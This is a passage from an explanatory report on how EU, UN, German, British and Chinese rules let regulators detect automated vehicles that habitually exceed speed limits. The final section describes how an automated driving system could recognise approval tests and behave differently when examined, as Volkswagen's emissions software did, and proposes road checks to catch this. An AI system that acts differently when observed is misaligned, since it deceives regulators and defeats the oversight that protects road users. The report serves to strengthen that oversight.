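The 2026 amendment extends parts of this system from suppliers to every organisation involved in developing, building or deploying the ADS, which could include a separate company that runs the taxi service. These parts are documented processes and internal audits. The manufacturer remains responsible for collecting and analysing incident data.

Finally, the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of driving tests. On the road, the ADS has to adjust its speed to different limit signs, obey signals and police officers, and cope with roadworks. It does this with no vehicle ahead, then behind a car and behind a motorcycle. On a test track, it has to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front and avoid hitting it when it brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² or more, but no time headway is required. The regulation does give figures for turning into the path of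 traffic that has priority. Unless traffic law sets a more specific rule, the ADS should never make the other driver brake harder than 3 m/s², given a reaction time of 1.5 seconds.

The regulation sets no minimum number of speed-limit signs. If the test route has 20 signs and the fleet speeds after one sign in fifty, the examiner has only a 33% chance of seeing it at least once. The examiner could also mistake a single stretch at 55 km/h for a slow response to the sign.

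### What manufacturers must report once vehicles are in use

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in service and report problems to the authorities. It must report any critical occurrence without delay. A critical occurrence is a collision that causes an injury needing medical help, sets off an air bag or does damage above a threshold. The manufacturer has a month to report certain other problems, such as the ADS driving outside the conditions it was designed for. Each year, it also reports the number of occurrences per hour or kilometre for a longer list that includes cybersecurity incidents and misuse by passengers.

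That list does not include traffic violations without a crash. The manufacturer might still have to report one, because the list gives only examples and the definition of a non-critical occurrence includes any circumstance that "has or may have influenced ADS safety". But a company that considers 55 km/h on a clear road harmless could reasonably decide not to report it.

Another clause requires the yearly report to show that the ADS meets the regulation's performance requirements, which include obeying speed limits and traffic rules. An authority could therefore reject a general assurance and ask what share of free-flowing driving time the fleet spent above the limit. The regulation doesn't require this figure, so an official would have to ask for it.

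The authority may also request the supporting data that the manufacturer used to prepare its report. Read narrowly, this wouldn't include speed traces that the manufacturer never analysed. The regulation separately requires the manufacturer to enable the transport operator to give authorities vehicle data and the recorder's contents. The recorder has an entry for intentionally crossing a lane marking, with a reason, but it is required to store that entry only if an emergency, a collision or a similar event follows within 30 seconds.

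Safety statistics cannot replace compliance data, because deaths are too rare to reveal a slight increase in risk from occasional speeding. The regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible benchmark. At that rate, a fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would average one death in almost two years.

### The new UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations of their kind. The version for countries that approve vehicles before sale, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as UN Regulation No. 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), it will enter into force for every country in the underlying agreement that has not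 objected or opted out of applying it on the date it takes effect. The other version, for countries such as the United States, takes effect only through each country's own process, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains.

Both texts depend heavily on the manufacturer's own evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group's co-chair reported to the forum that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, adds that the manufacturer's safety management needs periodic independent audits, internal and external.

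This approach suits a technology that differs between companies, because a fixed test might fit one design and miss the dangers of another. But it makes the wording of the safety case very important for traffic law. If a manufacturer claims that its vehicles exceed the speed limit by more than 3 km/h in less than 0.1% of free-flowing driving time, an authority can ask for the logs and check. A claim that the vehicles "respect speed limits" is harder to check, because the manufacturer and the authority first have to agree on what would disprove it.

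Manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The word "significant" could exclude mild speeding, as could the EU's focus on safety. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a European Commission paper of 2 October 2026 proposes changes for the next version of the regulation. They would define the classes of occurrence with measurable criteria and add "leading" indicators, which are meant to reveal a problem before it causes crashes. The share of driving time spent above the speed limit would make a good leading indicator. The paper also proposes confidentiality rules for the data, so the public might never see the figures.

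The drafting group expects final proposals for these changes by January 2029, according to its request for a mandate, also on GlobalAutoRegs. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA describes the 2026 rules as a beginning and not a final verdict on the technology.

UN Regulation No. 171 sets separate rules for driver assistance. Manufacturers must design the system to follow national traffic rules when it starts a manoeuvre, but when the driver starts one, the system only assists. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the phrase "shall be designed to" is used for requirements that are easier to verify from the design than from performance. An authority can therefore approve the system's approach to traffic law mainly by studying its control strategy. Measuring how the cars drive after approval is a separate task, and the driver's influence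 on speed complicates it.

### Germany's stored data

Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles is more specific about data. Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act requires the vehicle's registered keeper, often the company that runs the service, to store 13 kinds of data. They include position, speed, acceleration, software version, weather, commands sent to the vehicle from outside, and the times when a human approved an alternative manoeuvre.

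The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand these data whenever it needs them to monitor whether the vehicle is operating safely, even if there has been no crash or complaint. It could establish speeding from the vehicle's speed and position if it also had the applicable speed limit.

The weakness is that the Act requires the keeper to store the data on only four occasions: an intervention by the human who supervises the vehicle remotely, a conflict such as a crash or near miss, an unplanned lane change or swerve, and a disruption to operations. A vehicle that does 55 km/h on an empty road triggers none of these, so the authority could demand the file and find nothing about that trip. If a vehicle sped towards a junction and then had to swerve, the swerve would trigger storage.

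The stopped van case from the first section would leave a much better record under German law. If a driverless vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must stop in a safe state, propose a manoeuvre to the remote supervisor and wait for approval. The keeper must store the time of that approval. An official could then count how often a fleet's vehicles proposed crossing a solid line and how often the supervisor approved. The count would miss crossings that the software classified as lawful, because the vehicle would not have requested approval for them.

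### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. Before a vehicle can drive itself on the road, ministers must be satisfied that it can do so safely and legally. The Act defines "legally" as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This is more realistic than the EU's unconditional duty, since no system will obey every rule on every trip, but it requires someone to decide how much speeding is acceptable.

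Ministers must also publish a statement of safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver meets. In Waymo's measurements in San Francisco and Phoenix, between a third and a half of drivers were speeding. A manufacturer in Britain could not defend speeding by using similar figures to show that human drivers do the same. It might have a better case by showing that a careful driver would briefly exceed the limit in the same situation.

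The Act assigns responsibility to two kinds of company. The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is responsible for the vehicle, a licensed operator must also oversee its journeys. One company can hold both roles.

The Act gives the government more power over data than any of the European rules above. Regulations can require both kinds of company to collect information and share it routinely, and officials can demand more during an investigation. The government must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform overall and publish regular reports, so it has a legal reason to look for patterns before anyone complains. If a vehicle commits traffic infractions, ministers can order the company to correct the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

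A company commits a crime if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or withholds required information. The penalty is higher if the information is connected to a death or serious injury. The offence would cover conduct like Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging in San Francisco. It could also deter a developer from leaving a known speeding tolerance out of its safety case. It would have no effect on a habit that the developer had never measured and so didn't know about, unless developers also had a duty to measure compliance.

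The Act also creates inspectors who, like the NTSB, investigate incidents to prevent more of them, not to assign blame. Their investigations start from an incident, so they would not examine the speeding fleet, which has had none.

Much of the British system is not yet in operation. Chen and Hynd wrote in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (2025) that Britain would introduce its approval, authorisation and licensing schemes as ministers finalised the detailed regulations. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. It also said it would bring forward permits for passenger services, so that small pilots without a safety driver could start in spring 2026.

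In the meantime, the government has called for evidence, in June 2025 on the safety principles and in December 2025 on the wider system, including monitoring vehicles in use and investigating incidents. The best guide to its thinking on recorded data is the work that Chen and Hynd at TRL, a British research company, did for the transport department as part of Britain's contribution to the UN recorder rules.

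Chen and Hynd asked collision investigators which data they need and which would only be useful, then tested the list on invented incidents. They also designed a way to compare an ADS's planned actions, its actual actions and the manufacturer's claims in its safety case. An auditor of traffic compliance needs a similar comparison. However, the recorder saves detailed data only around triggering events, so ministers who want to find speeding on clear roads will have to use their power to require routine data.

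### China's live data

China's rules for trials come closest to continuous supervision. Under national rules that three ministries issued in 2021, vehicles in road tests and demonstration services must transmit their identity, driving mode, position and speed in real time. They must also keep a fuller record from at least 90 seconds before any crash or failure, including video of the surroundings and any remote commands. Companies must report a serious crash within 24 hours and file a progress report every six months.

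The live data would be enough for the official to detect the speeding habit without a crash, a complaint or the company's own analysis. A computer could check every reading against the limit on that road. A fleet of 100 vehicles sending one reading a second would produce 3.6 million readings in a ten-hour day, which an ordinary computer can process easily.

Chinese cities run the trials, so officials' access to the data depends on local arrangements. In some places a supervisory platform receives the data, while elsewhere officials may have to ask the company for it. Officials who have the data may not check it against speed limits. Chinese authorities could use it to measure how often robotaxis speed, but none appears to have published such an analysis.

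The trial rules don't apply to ordinary cars with driver assistance. For those, the industry ministry and the market regulator issued a notice in February 2025 that tightened oversight and required manufacturers to file software updates before releasing them. Officials could use these filings to decide when to check for changes in driving. But the filings don't describe how the cars drive after an update, and China's mandatory recorder for automated vehicles is designed mainly to record selected events.

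Continuous reporting increases the privacy risk from location records. An authority could reduce that risk by leaving out passengers' identities and deleting the readings after calculating the speeding rate.

The table compares the regimes on the test case.

| Regime | Data that could reveal the habit | Could the authority find it without a tip-off? |
|---|---|---|
| EU type approval | Yearly evidence that the ADS meets the performance requirements | Possibly, if it asks for speeding rates |
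| UN Regulation No. 185 | Safety case and reports of significant occurrences | Depends on what the manufacturer claims and what counts as significant |
| Germany | Speed and position, stored around certain events | Unlikely on a clear road |
| Britain, once fully in force | Whatever routine data the regulations require | Yes, if they require speed data |
| China, trial vehicles | Live position and speed | Yes, if someone compares them with speed limits |

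### Why approval tests can miss it

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of vehicles that behaved differently in tests and on the road. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in these cars could detect an emissions test from signals such as steering-wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

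In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that two Volkswagen diesel models had emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit on ordinary roads. The cars had passed their approval tests, and repeating those tests would have produced the same result. The researchers weren't looking for cheating, and they found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board, which didn't require access to the cars' software.

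An ADS has even more ways to detect a test. It tracks its exact position, so it could identify a test track, and its cameras can distinguish a foam dummy from a person. There is no public evidence that any developer has used this to deceive a regulator. A car can also behave differently in a test without any intent to deceive. Tesla's rolling stop, for example, operated only when the car detected no pedestrians nearby, so an examiner who placed a pedestrian at every junction would have seen a complete stop each time. Similarly, a planner that speeds only when the road is clear and the car is running late for a pick-up might never speed during an official test.

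Inspecting the software could reveal a written condition like Tesla's, but probably not a learned behaviour. Authorities can make tests harder to recognise by varying the route and the time, and the EU regulation already has them choose the combinations of test conditions. They should also confirm that the tested vehicle runs the same software version as the vehicles on sale. Even with these measures, a test covers only hours of driving by a fleet that operates for years.

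After the Volkswagen case, the EU added emissions tests on ordinary roads and required national authorities to check vehicles already on the market. Similar checks on compliance with traffic law would be cheap. Two number-plate cameras a kilometre apart can measure a car's average speed. Where the limit is 50 km/h, a car travelling at the limit takes 72 seconds between them and one travelling at 55 km/h takes about 65.5, so a one-second timing error would not hide the difference. A regulator could keep the readings for registered automated vehicles and immediately delete everyone else's.

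Existing speed cameras would usually miss a habit of slight speeding, because police set them to ignore small excesses. In Britain, police guidance generally sets the enforcement threshold at 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. For the regulator to calculate how often automated vehicles speed, the cameras would have to record every pass by one, including lawful passes. They should also be moved from time to time, since a planner's map can include the locations of fixed cameras.

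Inspectors could also ride as ordinary passengers with a satellite receiver. They would need to cover about 150 independent stretches of road, or 15 trips with ten stretches each, to have a 95% chance of seeing a habit that occurs on one stretch in fifty. For much rarer habits, they would still need the operator's data. Inspectors should book through normal accounts, because an operator that knew who they were could send a car with different settings.

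Road measurements would give a regulator in any of these countries its own grounds for demanding the logs, without waiting for a passenger complaint or a crash. The measurements alone can't distinguish a deliberate tolerance from an outdated map.
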